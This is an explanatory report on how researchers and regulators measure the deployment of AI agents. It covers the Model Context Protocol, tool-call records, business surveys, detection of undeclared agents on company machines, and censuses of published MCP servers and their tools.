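# Measuring the deployment of AI agents and the complexity of the tasks they perform

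## AI agents, their tools and what deployment means

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools in a loop to carry out a task. On its own, a language model takes in text and produces text. A tool is a function the model can call to read, analyse or change something outside itself. Tools can let it search a company's files, run a program, send a message or move money. The model calls a tool, receives the result, works out the next step and carries on until it has finished or needs human input. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, works this way, as do agents that book flights or trade cryptocurrency.

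Researchers and regulators want to know how widely people use such agents, for what work, how hard that work is and how closely anyone supervises it. No single record covers all of this. Agents leave traces in public software catalogues, download counters, the logs of companies that run the models and the mailboxes of people they write to. Measuring deployment therefore starts with deciding what counts as an agent and which event each trace belongs to.

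The word "agent" has no settled meaning. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, compare seven definitions from computer science. The oldest, from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's 1995 textbook, covers anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through effectors, which arguably includes a thermostat. The OECD post *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* separates single AI agents from "agentic AI", meaning several coordinated agents that pursue complex objectives over long periods. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it take actions. This definition is easier to apply because tool calls are recorded and can be counted, while it is much harder to check whether a system has goals of its own. But it is also broad, covering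 both an assistant that sends one reminder and a system that rewrites software for hours.

### One request, from prompt to sent email

Suppose a consultant asks an AI assistant to move her Tuesday client meeting to Thursday and tell the client. The assistant connects to her calendar and email through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to tools. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* (November 2024) presented MCP as a way to avoid building a custom connection for every new data source.

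The Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), part of the current specification, divides the work among three kinds of program. The host is the application the consultant types into; it runs the conversation and enforces permissions. An MCP server is a program that offers one or more tools, from the user's computer or a remote machine. A client is a small component inside the host that connects it to exactly one server. The consultant's host runs two clients, one for a calendar server and one for an email server.

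Each client first sends its server a `tools/list` message. The server returns a definition of each tool it offers, with the tool's name, a description in ordinary language and a schema of the inputs the tool accepts. The calendar server might offer `find_events`, `check_availability` and `update_event`, and the email server might offer `send_email`. The host gives the model these definitions together with the consultant's sentence.

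The model selects `find_events`, and the client sends the server a `tools/call` message with the tool's name and its arguments, here the name of the consultant's client and a date. The server runs the function and returns the result, which the host passes back to the model. This exchange is one tool call. The model then calls `check_availability` for Thursday, `update_event` to move the meeting and `send_email` to inform the consultant's client. It reports that it has finished and stops, which ends the turn. A turn is the agent's work from one human message until the agent stops. The consultant's one request produced one turn, four tool calls on two servers and two changes outside the model.

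She may or may not have approved those two changes. The Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the part of the specification that covers these exchanges, recommends that a person always be able to refuse a tool call and that clients log tool use for audit. Neither is required, so two assistants that both comply with the standard can leave very different evidence of supervision.

| Event | Record it leaves | Who holds the record |
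|---|---|---|
| A developer publishes the calendar server | A catalogue entry and a software package | The operators of the registries |
| The consultant's firm installs it | One more download | The package registry |
| She types her request | The prompt and the conversation around it | The host, and the company that runs the model |
| The model selects a tool | The tool's name, its arguments and the preceding conversation | The host, and the company that runs the model |
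| The server runs the tool | The call and its result, without the conversation | Whoever operates the server |
| The meeting moves | A changed calendar entry | The calendar service |
| The email goes out | A sent message | The email service and the client |

The host has the most complete record of a task. The protocol is designed so that servers receive only the information they need and cannot read the full conversation or see into one another. In July 2026, the Model Context Protocol (2026) project also removed sessions from the standard, so each request is now independent. If a calendar server receives three calls from the same task, the protocol gives it no way to link them unless the server's developer has built in an identifier for the model to pass along. The same release put the tool's name in a header on requests sent over the web, so a company that routes its agents' traffic through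 a gateway can count calls to each tool without opening the messages.

The company that runs the model receives the conversation up to each tool call, but when other firms build agents on its models, it may see only separate requests. Anthropic reports that it has no reliable way to join these requests into sessions. It also cannot determine whether a financial trade that its model ordered went through, or whether a person reviewed the result.

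The first two rows of the table concern registries, which are of two kinds. A package registry, such as npm for JavaScript or PyPI for Python, stores the code that people download. A catalogue stores descriptions that point to the code. The Model Context Protocol (2025) project opened a preview of its official catalogue in September 2025, with information that server maintainers supply about their own products. According to its documentation, *The MCP Registry*, the catalogue does not accept private servers, such as those on a company's internal network. If the consultant's firm had written its own private calendar server, the agent would still move the meeting, but both public rows would be blank.

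Even the number of tool calls is an imperfect measure of what an agent does. A failed call returns a result with an error flag, so it is counted even though it adds nothing to the calendar. If a server needs a missing detail, it returns a request for input and the client sends the call again under a new number, so one action produces two call messages. Agents that write code complicate the count more. *From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution* (Felendler, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer arrangement in which the model writes a single program that calls the tools it needs, and a separate environment runs the program. The consultant's four calls could then appear in the model's conversation as one program, while the two servers would still receive four calls in total. A fall in calls per task, measured at the model, might therefore mean only that developers had changed how the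 calls are made.

### Capability and deployment

Capability is what a model can do in a test, while deployment is what people allow and ask agents to do. Much of the public discussion of agents is based on capability, because tests produce clean numbers. One well-known example is the time horizon, which is how long a task would take a human if a model can complete it at a stated success rate.

Even if a model passed every scheduling test, the results would not show whether a consultant's firm has connected an email tool, whether the calendar tool can change entries as well as read them, or whether she would trust an assistant with an important client. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a study of some 177,000 published tools, gives the example of ChatGPT, which can reach a user's Google Drive only if the user enables a tool made for it, a browser tool with login details, or a code tool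 with the right credentials. The model is the same whether the user has enabled all of these tools or none.

Test conditions also differ from working conditions. Anthropic points out that a time-horizon test is run in an idealised setting, without human interaction or real consequences, whereas agents at work pause to ask questions and people interrupt them. Capability limits what an agent can do successfully, but not what people ask it to do. An agent that is bad at its job can still delete a live database it has access to, so a low test score is not evidence that a deployment is harmless.

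One also cannot infer a model's capability from its deployment. People may leave a capable model unused because their employer forbids it or checking its work takes too long. Heavy use is weak evidence of quality, and the OECD warns against confusing adoption with maturity.

### Action space, autonomy and goal complexity

Stein separates three properties that descriptions of agents as "more powerful" or "more agentic" tend to conflate. The action space is the set of actions an agent can take, which is determined by its tools. Autonomy is how far the agent decides and acts without human direction, which depends on how it is configured. Goal complexity is the agent's ability to pursue high-level objectives by breaking them into steps and adapting the plan, which depends on the underlying model and its memory.

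The consultant's assistant shows how each can change while the others stay the same. Removing `send_email` shrinks the action space, because the assistant can still draft the message but somebody else must send it. With the tool restored, switching off the confirmation prompts raises autonomy without changing what the assistant can do. If the assistant is then given a stronger model with a better memory and asked to reschedule a six-month project across four firms, the goal is far more complex, though the tools and permissions are the same. This last change combines a better model with a harder request. It is useful to distinguish the two, because an agent capable of running the project may spend its days moving single meetings, and a measurement of tasks would record only the meetings.

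The separation is useful but imperfect, especially for autonomy. If autonomy is a matter of configuration, one can read it off the software. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* takes this approach and scores the orchestration code, the program that runs the agent, without running it. Anthropic instead treats autonomy as something that emerges from a deployment and depends on the model's behaviour, how the user supervises it and the product's design. On that view, one can tell from the code of the consultant's assistant whether it can act without approval, but needs a log of its use to tell whether she lets it. Both are worth measuring. Tools also affect the other two properties. For example, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel observe that access to outside knowledge can raise the complexity of the goals an agent can handle.

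Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe an agent more fully, using a profile with four dimensions, each on a scale from 0 to 5. The autonomy scale, adapted from the one engineers use for self-driving cars, runs from complete dependence on a human principal to action without oversight. Efficacy combines how much an agent can change its environment with how consequential that environment is. Goal complexity runs from no goal to goals the agent generates for itself, and generality runs from no task to the entire range of human cognitive work. Their four worked examples use systems that are now old, but they show how the profile works.

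| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5, without tools | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo's driverless car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

These scores don't produce a single ranking, because the car scores highest on autonomy and efficacy but below both chatbots on generality. Averaging them would be a mistake, since they are ordered categories and the step from 1 to 2 may not equal the step from 3 to 4. The efficacy scale also fits software agents poorly. Its categories are simulated environments, environments where the agent affects the world only through human intermediaries, and physical environments. An assistant that moves a real meeting and sends a real email doesn't fit clearly into any of them. The most durable part of the scheme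 may be the idea that a profile describes a deployment. The same model can have very different profiles when developers give it different tools and put it in different surroundings, so a profile needs revising when the deployment changes.

### The quantities behind the word "deployment"

"How widely deployed are AI agents?" combines at least six questions. Availability concerns which tools exist for agents to call, and includes the consultant's calendar server from the day it is published, even if nobody installs it. The number of users is how many people or organisations use agents, and she adds one. Volume of use measures activity, such as her four tool calls or her single turn. The kind of task, in her case, is clerical. The task's complexity is low by most measures, and it might take a person five minutes. Supervision depends on what she approved, checked or interrupted.

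Which kind of work dominates agent use can depend on whether one counts users, tasks or tool calls. Suppose ten consultants each ask an agent to move one meeting, which takes four tool calls, and one programmer asks an agent to repair a piece of software, which takes 400. Scheduling then accounts for about 91% of users and of tasks (ten of eleven), but only about 9% of tool calls (40 of 440). Anthropic acknowledges this effect in its own sample of tool calls, where work that takes many actions carries more weight than work that takes only a few.

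Researchers need a common list of tasks to compare kinds of task across studies. Most of the work discussed here uses the list in O*NET, a free public database sponsored by the US Department of Labor that profiles more than 900 occupations. It contains over 19,000 task statements, grouped into about 2,000 detailed work activities, then 325 intermediate ones and 41 general ones. A researcher can match a tool or a request to a task statement and report the result at whichever level the data support.

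The occupations follow the Standard Occupational Classification (SOC), which all federal agencies must use when they publish occupational data, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Revising the Standard Occupational Classification*. The shared codes let researchers compare counts of agent tasks with official figures on jobs. O*NET divides some SOC occupations more finely, and its current list has 1,016 titles, 923 of them with full data. The current SOC dates from 2018, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *2028 SOC Revision* describes plans to replace it from 2028, so a data series that spans the change will need a conversion table. The codes describe the work rather than the worker, so moving a meeting would probably match a task of secretaries and administrative assistants even if a consultant delegated it and no secretary was involved.

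## Choosing a source of evidence for the question asked

A financial regulator who hears that AI agents have begun to move money will want to know what is coming, how much of it is already happening, who is doing it, and whether the banks that others depend on are involved. No single source answers all of these questions. Public software catalogues help show what is coming, but they contain almost nothing about any particular bank because banks rarely publish their internal tools. If the regulator writes to a bank, the answer will be precise, but it will arrive months later and cover only what the bank has already done.

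### Four sources compared

Stein, of the UK AI Security Institute, compares four sources a government could use: public agent tools; web scraping (automatically collecting news, job advertisements and company websites); interviews and surveys of regulated companies; and the usage records of companies that provide models or agents.

| | Public agent tools | Web scraping | Interviews and surveys of regulated firms | Providers' usage records |
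|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | Yes | Yes | No, months or years later | Partly, once people use the agent |
| Wide coverage | Partly, mostly developers | Partly, agents and some tools | Partly, critical firms | Yes, depending on data agreements |
| Precise about who uses what | No | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Covers high-stakes uses | Partly, public tools only | Partly, public announcements only | Yes, where firms must answer | Partly, since providers probably don't monitor the highest-stakes uses |
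| Cheap and available | Yes | Partly | No | Partly, with access to private data |

These ratings are Stein's own judgements, and the survey column applies to firms that a regulator supervises. A telephone survey of thousands of ordinary businesses covers much more of the economy, but in much less detail.

Stein recommends starting with public tools when nobody yet knows which uses matter, then adding surveys, interviews and usage records. For example, a regulator might notice that developers are publishing tools that send money, ask the banks most likely to be affected whether they allow such tools, and then ask model providers how often agents call them. Each step costs more than the last, but the regulator learns from the earlier steps what to ask and whom to ask.

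UK finance shows why a regulator might want something faster than a survey. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a joint survey with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), found that 75% of firms used AI. It was published in November 2024, the same month Anthropic released MCP. The survey runs every two years, and the authorities planned the next edition for 2026, according to JD Supra's *BoE and PRA Response On AI In Financial Services* (2026). Meanwhile, British banks had begun to pilot agents. In Reuters' *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025), the FCA's chief data officer expected the first consumer products to arrive "in earnest" early in 2026. Throughout 2025, anyone relying on the survey alone would have had only figures collected before MCP existed. The AI Security Institute's tool monitor, on which it has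 worked with the Bank, attempts to fill that gap.

### Do published tools give early warning?

The argument for watching public tools depends on lead time, the interval between a tool's appearance in public and the wider deployment it signals. Stein gives two main examples. The first is an unofficial Google Calendar server that a developer published on the code-hosting site GitHub on 5 December 2024, a few weeks after the release of MCP. Anthropic added a built-in calendar tool to its assistant in April 2025 and OpenAI added one to ChatGPT in August, so the server preceded them by about four and eight months. The second is a wallet server for Coinbase, the cryptocurrency exchange, which appeared on GitHub in January 2025 and became official in April. Coinbase announced an agent wallet on its website in the middle of the year. When Stein made the comparison, agent wallets had not yet appeared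 in interviews or surveys.

These two cases show that public tools can appear before big deployments, but not that they are an early indicator in general, because Stein chose the cases after the outcome was known. A forecaster also hardly needed GitHub to predict the calendar case, since a calendar is one of the first things anyone would connect to an assistant. Two successes cannot show how often a new kind of public tool is not followed by a big deployment, or how often a big deployment arrives with no public tool before it, and both rates are needed to judge the indicator.

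A proper test would start from a list fixed in advance. Suppose that in January a researcher writes down 1,200 kinds of task that an agent might do, and finds that developers have published a server for 200 of them. A year later she checks which tasks the major assistants now support with a built-in tool, and counts 40. If 30 of these come from the 200 with an early server and 10 from the other 1,000, the results are:

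- 15% of the tasks with an early server gained a built-in tool (30 of 200), against 1% of the rest (10 of 1,000).
- 75% of the new built-in tools had a public forerunner (30 of 40).
- 85% of the warnings were false within the year (170 of 200).

In this invented case, public tools would be a real signal, but a single tool would be a poor basis for action. The researcher would also need to report the typical lead time and compare it with what she could have learned from press releases. She should repeat the exercise on recent tools, because hobbyists naturally publish before large companies in the first months of a new protocol, and that head start may shrink. Coding agents also now make servers easy to write, so the existence of one is probably weaker evidence than it was in 2024.

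A warning that a built-in calendar tool is coming concerns a product launch, but a regulator usually cares about use. Stein suggests only that large-scale downloads "might foreshadow" use in the wider population. Testing that would require comparing downloads with later records from model providers.

### Asking the people who build agents

Practitioners can describe what no public catalogue contains, such as why a team limits its agent and what happens when the agent fails. The most detailed study is *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025). Between April and November 2025, the researchers interviewed 20 teams with agents in production or in pilots and ran a 47-question online survey. They recruited respondents through a Berkeley summit and online course, an industry meetup and social networks. Of the 306 valid responses, they based their main results on the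 86 that described a system in production or a pilot.

Pan and colleagues' best-known figure is that 68% of deployed agents carry out at most ten steps before a person intervenes (in some places the paper says "fewer than 10"). Every question was optional and only 60 people answered this one, so the figure represents about 41 systems. The sample was not random, and Pan and colleagues acknowledge that respondents probably skew towards people in their own professional networks. Even with a random sample of 60, the margin of error would run from roughly 56% to 80%. Four of the paper's authors work at Intesa Sanpaolo, an Italian bank, which may help explain why respondents placed 44% of systems in finance and banking.

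The figure also counts each system once, however many people use it. About a quarter of the deployed agents served between tens of thousands and more than a million users a day, while 43% served hundreds. If the few largest products let their agents run for hundreds of steps, most agent activity could be long-running even though most systems stop at ten steps. The paper advises against reading its results as "fixed prevalence estimates".

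The interviews are stronger evidence for how teams control their agents. Sixteen of the 20 teams set the order of the steps in advance and let the agent complete each one. One agent that prepares insurance approval requests always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews medical necessity, then identifies risks. Another team's agent can read its company's systems and write bug reports, but cannot change anything. Teams restricted their agents in these ways because they could not otherwise make the agents reliable enough.

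*Putting agentic AI systems to work* (Rendtorff-Smith and Harayama, 2026) draws on OECD interviews with practitioners in 25 organisations across 11 countries, including AI developers, companies and public bodies. None of the organisations had deployed agentic AI with unrestricted autonomy, and many used checkpoints, at which the agent must wait for a person's approval. This is weak evidence about organisations in general, because the sample is small and an organisation that had removed all its controls would have little reason to volunteer. The study also uses the OECD's narrower definition of agentic AI, which covers only systems of several agents.

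*Workplace AI agent use rises, but oversight stays key* (Salivio, 2026) reports a larger survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, of 1,100 developers and technology professionals in 177 countries. Use of agents at work rose from 31% to 59% in a year and daily use from 14% to 37%, while 63% said they rarely or never let an agent finish a task without human intervention. The survey averages about six respondents per country, too few for national comparisons, and the measured rise is reliable only if the two years' samples are comparable. But a near doubling of overall use, with an even larger proportional rise in daily use, would be hard to explain by sampling alone.

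### Documenting the products

Another approach is to study the agents on sale. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) started with 95 candidate products for *The 2025 AI Agent Index* and kept 30. To qualify, an agent had to work with limited supervision, make at least three tool calls by itself, be able to change things outside the model and handle loosely specified tasks. It also needed signs of importance, such as 10,000 searches or a developer worth at least $1 billion. Finally, it had to be publicly available, usable without programming skill and suitable for general work.

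These rules exclude company-internal agents and specialist products for law or coding, which a sector regulator may care about most. Claude Code qualifies because people can use it for general tasks, but GitHub Copilot does not because it is a narrower coding tool. The rules also mean that the number of entries can't be used to measure a trend. It fell from 67 in the previous edition to 30 because of a decision to study fewer products in more depth.

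The index has 45 fields for each product, which the researchers filled from public documents and correspondence with developers, without testing the products. They wrote "None" when they had confirmed that a feature was absent and "None found" when they could find no public information. Any inventory should make the same distinction. Of 240 fields on safety, 135 had no public information, and only four of the 30 agents came with safety evaluations specific to the agent. Nearly all of the products depended on the GPT, Claude or Gemini model families, so a regulator can see which few companies to approach for usage records. The index does not measure how much people use the products.

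### Official surveys that count agents

Government statisticians survey businesses at a scale that researchers can't match, but they seldom separate agents from other AI. The clearest exception is *AI Adoption Research*, a survey commissioned by the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and last updated in February 2026. Interviewers telephoned 3,500 private businesses with at least five employees between February and May 2025 and asked for the person responsible for technology. They found that 16% of businesses used AI and that 7% of those used agentic AI, or about 1% of businesses overall. That estimate is already old for such a fast-moving subject, and it depends on a few dozen firms.

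Statistics Canada has newer data but a less precise category. *Business conditions in Canada, second quarter of 2026* (2026) reports that 19.2% of businesses had used AI to produce goods or deliver services over the previous year, and that 28.2% of those had used "virtual agents or chat bots". That is about 5% of all businesses, but the category doesn't distinguish a shop whose website answers questions about opening hours from a firm whose agent pays invoices. The label is also easy to misread. The Logic, a Canadian business publication, called the category "AI agents or chatbots" when it covered an earlier edition. In Britain, the list of AI technologies that the ONS, the national statistics office, reported for June 2026 ranged from large language models to robotics but had no entry for agents.

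Private surveys produce much higher numbers. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Report finds uneven AI adoption in financial services* (2026) reports that 52% of financial firms are experimenting with agentic AI. Burges Salmon's *An eye on AI in financial services*, a law firm's summary of the same survey, adds that about 21% had gone beyond the pilot stage. *Canadian firms slow to employ AI agents, survey shows* (Hemmadi, 2026) covers a poll of software executives by an investment firm and a research company. Staufer and colleagues cite a mid-2025 McKinsey survey of 1,993 companies.

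| Reported in | Who answered | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSIT | UK businesses, early 2025 | Using agentic AI | About 1% |
| Statistics Canada | Canadian businesses, spring 2026 | Using virtual agents or chatbots | About 5% |
| Burges Salmon | Financial firms | Agentic AI beyond the pilot stage | About 21% |
| Hemmadi | Executives at large and growing Canadian business-software companies | Having "adopted" agentic AI | 44% |
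| Cambridge Judge Business School | Financial firms | Experimenting with agentic AI | 52% |
| Salivio | Developers and technology professionals | Using agents at work | 59% |
| Staufer and colleagues | Companies in McKinsey's survey | At least experimenting with agents | 62% |

These figures could all be accurate, because they differ in date, in who was asked, and in how much a firm must do to be counted. The two figures for financial firms show the effect of the last difference most clearly, since they come from one survey. Counting experiments as well as serious deployments more than doubles the result.

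### How wording and weighting move the numbers

The best evidence that wording affects reported adoption comes from a change the US Census Bureau made in November 2025. It stopped asking whether a firm used AI "in producing goods or services" and began asking whether the firm used it in "any of its business functions". Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, compared the two series across five large industries. Reported adoption rose by 47% in professional services and by 159% in manufacturing, from about 5% of manufacturers to about 12%. Manufacturers' actual use of AI need not have changed, because a firm that used AI only for marketing could now answer yes.

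The unit of counting matters as much. Allen notes that at the end of 2025, about 18% of US firms had adopted AI, about 41% of workers used generative AI for work, and 78% of the labour force worked at firms that had adopted AI. Suppose there are ten firms, nine with ten employees each and one with 910. If only the large firm uses AI, and 300 of its staff do so, then 10% of firms use AI, 30% of workers use it, and 91% of workers are employed at a firm that does. US workers are also concentrated in large firms, though less so than in this example. Firms with 250 or more employees make up under 1% of all US firms but employ 56% of workers. Weighting changes the adoption rate even within one Census survey. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) reports a rate of 18% of firms, which rises to 32% when larger employers count for more.

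Sampling explains an equally large gap between two estimates of AI use in UK finance. The UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* cites the DSIT survey, in which 21% of finance and real-estate businesses used AI, and a Bank of England and FCA survey, in which 75% of firms did. The first sample includes estate agents and small brokers, while the second consists of firms that the two authorities regulate. The second is the better source for a supervisor of large banks, even though it is old.

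Respondents to a survey about agents must also know what the word "agent" means. The consultant's firm uses an agent under Anthropic's broad definition but not under the OECD's. If she answers a survey herself, she may think of her scheduling assistant as a calendar feature. EIG (2026), a US think tank, warns that workers often do not realise that specialised software contains AI, and agents built into office products will make this worse. Senior leaders may instead overstate AI use. Allen suggests that they now face pressure to report it as a sign of efficiency.

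A survey question about AI agents would work better if it described the behaviour and left out the word "agent": "In the last two weeks, has AI software changed a file, sent a message or made a payment for your business, choosing the steps itself?" A second question could ask whether someone approved each action. Survey designers would need to test such wording, but the answers would be comparable from year to year.

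Spending records avoid the wording problem. *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption*, by the payments company Ramp, reports that 46.6% of businesses use AI, judging by what they buy. But Ramp can observe only businesses whose spending passes through its systems, and its records miss the use of free tools. When a subscription covers both a chatbot and an agent, the records also don't show which one the staff use.

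### Finding agents that nobody declared

If the consultant had installed her assistant without telling anyone, her firm's head of technology would honestly tell an interviewer that the firm used no agents. DSIT acknowledges that its survey provides no insight into this "shadow AI". A company has to examine its own computers to find it.

Canale and Soulis (2026) explain in *Detecting Shadow AI* why agents are difficult to identify from their behaviour. An agent on a laptop typically keeps a connection open to a remote service and runs commands, but so do ordinary software installers. Canale and Soulis argue that every agent could have a "behavioural twin", the same program connected to a service unrelated to AI, and that no rule based on behaviour alone can tell the two apart.

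Their open-source program, Agent Detector, therefore identifies the service that a program connects to. It compares the addresses Windows has recently looked up with a list of 184 entries for language-model services, and checks whether the program making the connection also runs commands. It then looks for installed agents, traces of past runs and the configuration files in which agents list their MCP servers. It runs every hour and never reads the content of anyone's work. If a scan turns up an agent, a message appears on the screen and the user has to confirm having read it, but the program does not block anything.

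Canale and Soulis tested Agent Detector on one workstation with 12 artificial agents, three other AI components and nine harmless workloads, repeating each test five times. Two simple behavioural rules wrongly flagged every harmless workload that resembled an agent. Agent Detector flagged none of these and found each agent in most of its runs. The test is too small to give an error rate for a real company, but it does reveal gaps in detection. Some providers share network addresses with unrelated services, so the program can recognise a connection to them only during the one to five minutes that Windows stores the provider's domain name. It also misses very short-lived agents and those that reach a model through an unlisted intermediary.

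An agent that worked intermittently showed up in about one scan in three. A company that scanned once and found 100 such agents could estimate that it had about 300 in total. Eight scans would miss a given agent about 4% of the time (two-thirds to the eighth power) if the scans were independent. They might not be, because an hourly scan could miss an agent every time if the agent ran only during the same few minutes of each hour.

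Inspecting machines can produce high figures. Canale and Soulis cite a vendor's data on nearly 10,000 developer environments, in which 50.8% of developers had at least one MCP server installed. This is consistent with the figure of 1% of British businesses in the DSIT survey, since developers are the heaviest users and an installed server may go unused. A regulator cannot scan other people's laptops, but it could ask critical firms to scan their own and report the counts. Those counts would still omit agents that run entirely in a provider's cloud, which leave no trace on the laptop.

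## Building a census of published agent tools

No public catalogue lists every agent tool, and many catalogue entries are duplicates, abandoned experiments or pages that merely mention MCP. Anyone counting tools must decide where to search, what qualifies as an MCP server and how to find the tools inside it. Because researchers make these decisions differently, counts in papers published in 2026 range from about 2,300 to more than 120,000 MCP projects.

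### From search results to a list of tools

Stein assembled a dataset of 177,436 tools in five steps:

1. Search GitHub for repositories whose name, description, tags or README contains the phrase "mcp server". A repository holds a project's code and its history, and the README is the document that introduces it.
2. Add the servers on Smithery, a commercial registry whose listings researchers can download automatically, and check two well-known lists of servers for anything missing.
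3. Remove duplicates and every project without at least one star, which is a bookmark from a GitHub user.
4. Have a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, read each README and decide whether the project is an actual MCP server or only documentation and links.
5. Have the model copy out the name and description of each tool in the README, and drop servers with no clearly defined tools.

Stein started with 73,338 candidates and ended with 19,388 servers (26%), with about nine tools each. GitHub supplied 16,956 and Smithery 2,437. The two lists added no servers, because the other searches had already found all 1,366 of theirs. This suggests that the searches missed few well-known servers, but it is weak evidence about obscure ones, since people who maintain such lists mostly pick servers they have heard of.

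### What each filter loses

Stein gives one figure for the whole process, so it is unclear how many of the 53,950 lost entries each filter removed. Anyone repeating the exercise should record the count after each step.

The star rule probably accounts for many of the losses. *A Large-Scale Evolvable Dataset for Model Context Protocol Ecosystem and Security Analysis* (Lin, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) reports star counts for about 13,000 servers on the marketplace MCP.so, 81% of which had ten stars or fewer. Stein would keep those with one to ten stars, so the loss could be much smaller than 81%. The rule is a reasonable way to remove exercises that only their author has looked at, but it also removes projects too new to have attracted a star. A server published in late January 2026 had only days to get one before Stein's last collection on 1 February, so the counts for the final weeks are probably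 too low.

The search phrase misses servers that developers describe in other words or another language. *MCP-Eco* (Tounoussi, Sayagh and colleagues, 2026) reduced this problem by also searching code for the software components that MCP servers use. Neither approach finds private servers.

The model can wrongly accept entries or wrongly reject them, and even a small error rate matters when so many are rejected. If 5% of the 53,950 rejected entries were real servers that met all the other rules, Stein's dataset would be missing about 2,700 servers, or 14% of its present size. The human checks that Stein describes cover a later step, in which the model classified tools. Reading a random sample of a few hundred rejected entries would be an easy way to estimate how many servers were wrongly excluded.

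A list of tools taken from READMEs omits any tool the developer did not document. It can also include tools that do not exist, because Stein told the model to list every tool, function or capability mentioned, and a feature described in a README may not be a separate tool. Tang, Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Understanding the Hierarchical Structure and Functional Landscape of the Model Context Protocol*, instead searched the source code with programs they wrote to recognise the patterns developers use to register tools in seven programming languages. They found 1,328,233 tools in 110,482 projects.

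That is 7.5 times Stein's total. Tang and colleagues had 5.7 times as many projects and found 1.3 times as many tools per project (12.0 against 9.2), which multiply to about 7.5. Most of the difference comes from which projects they included. The rest may come from reading the code, though their data are also more recent and servers may have added tools. Their method also has a gap in coverage, because 11% of the projects they collected were mainly in other programming languages.

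A third method is to start each server and send it the `tools/list` request that an agent's client would send. This gives the most accurate results for servers that respond, but many need a password or local setup. Tounoussi and colleagues combined this method with tool lists copied from Glama, another marketplace, and labelled every record with its origin. Their dataset has 284,845 tool records, in which the same tool can appear once from each source. The official MCP registry can't be used to count tools because its format has no field for tool definitions. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026), a study of how servers change after publication, examined all 72,606 version records in the registry and found no tool definitions.

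### Snapshot dates and later changes

On 1 October 2025, Stein collected the READMEs of servers created before that month, and on 1 February 2026, those of newer servers. The growth curve dates each server's tools to the server's creation.

Suppose a developer published a calendar server with three tools in December 2024, added five in June 2025 and two more in December 2025. Stein's data would show eight tools from December 2024 onwards. The five tools from June would appear six months too early, and the last two would never appear. This backdating makes the early counts too high. Deletions make counts too low, because servers that developers removed before October 2025 are missing from every month.

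Such changes are common. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026), a test of how agents handle changing tools, gathered 9,273 past versions of 515 servers, or about 18 each. The official registry held an average of 3.4 versions per server in August 2026, less than a year after its preview opened. Many updates only fix faults, but others could let a server that reads a calendar also delete entries, which a regulator would want to know. GitHub keeps the history of each file, so a researcher could recover the README from the end of each month and date each tool by its first appearance.

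### Marking company servers

Most published servers come from individuals, so the dataset may not reflect what businesses offer. Stein marked a server as "official" if the two GitHub lists attributed it to a legally registered company, such as PayPal, Stripe or Google. These servers have 8,469 tools, just under 5% of the total, but they account for more than half of the downloads. Stein used them to check whether the main findings also hold for company products.

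The label depends on the people who maintain the lists, so a company that never asked for a listing may not have it. A company that has the label also may not control the environment in which the agent acts. PayPal's own server gives agents access to PayPal, where the company can limit what they do, but Microsoft's official Playwright server controls a web browser and can take agents to websites that have no connection to Microsoft.

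### Why other censuses reach other totals

The earliest counts repeated the marketplaces' own figures. *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (Hou, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) listed 15 collections on 27 March 2025. The largest, MCP.so, had 4,774 servers, and Anthropic's official collection had 320. The 15 figures add up to 15,763, but the collections overlap, so the number of distinct servers was lower. Around the same time, *From Docs to Descriptions* (2026) compared three of the largest marketplaces and found 3,494 servers only on MCP.so and 862 on all three, which would be counted three times if the marketplaces' totals were added together. Using only one marketplace would have missed thousands of servers.

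Tang and colleagues' data show how large this effect has become. They collected 414,733 records from 17 marketplaces, of which 368,754 led to a usable repository. After they merged records that pointed to the same repository and retrieved the code, 124,267 projects remained. The Chinese marketplace mcpmarket.cn alone had 134,905 valid records, more than the number of distinct projects on all 17 sites. Many of those records almost certainly point to the same repository as another record on the site.

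The usual rule is to merge listings that share a repository, but this counts several servers in one repository as a single server. It also counts a copied project as new, because the copy has its own address. *MCPZoo* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) dealt with copies by comparing the text of the code and configuration files and keeping one server from each group of close matches. It reduced 129,059 listings to 56,053 distinct servers.

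"Duplicate" can also mean that two tools do the same job. In *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, Afsar (2026) compared the wording of tool descriptions and found that only 2.8% were near-duplicates, all of them within a single server. Tang and colleagues instead grouped tools by function and found at least one alternative for 98.5% of the tools they could classify. For example, 18 tools from different servers send an email through Gmail. Independent developers evidently build tools with the same function and describe them in different words. The number of distinct functions, which Tang and colleagues put at 58,915, is therefore the better measure of what agents can do, while the number of tools, including all 18 for Gmail, is the better measure of how much developers are building.

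Censuses also differ in whether a server has to work to be counted. Guo, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem*, collected 17,630 entries and judged 8,656 of them (49%) valid, describing the rest as abandoned, placeholders or otherwise unusable. The valid share was 43% on MCP.so and 26% on MCP Market. Wu and colleagues used a stricter test. They had an automated system try to build each server, using the error messages to retry failed builds, and then checked that the server answered basic requests. They confirmed that 16,356 servers ran, or 29% of the distinct ones.

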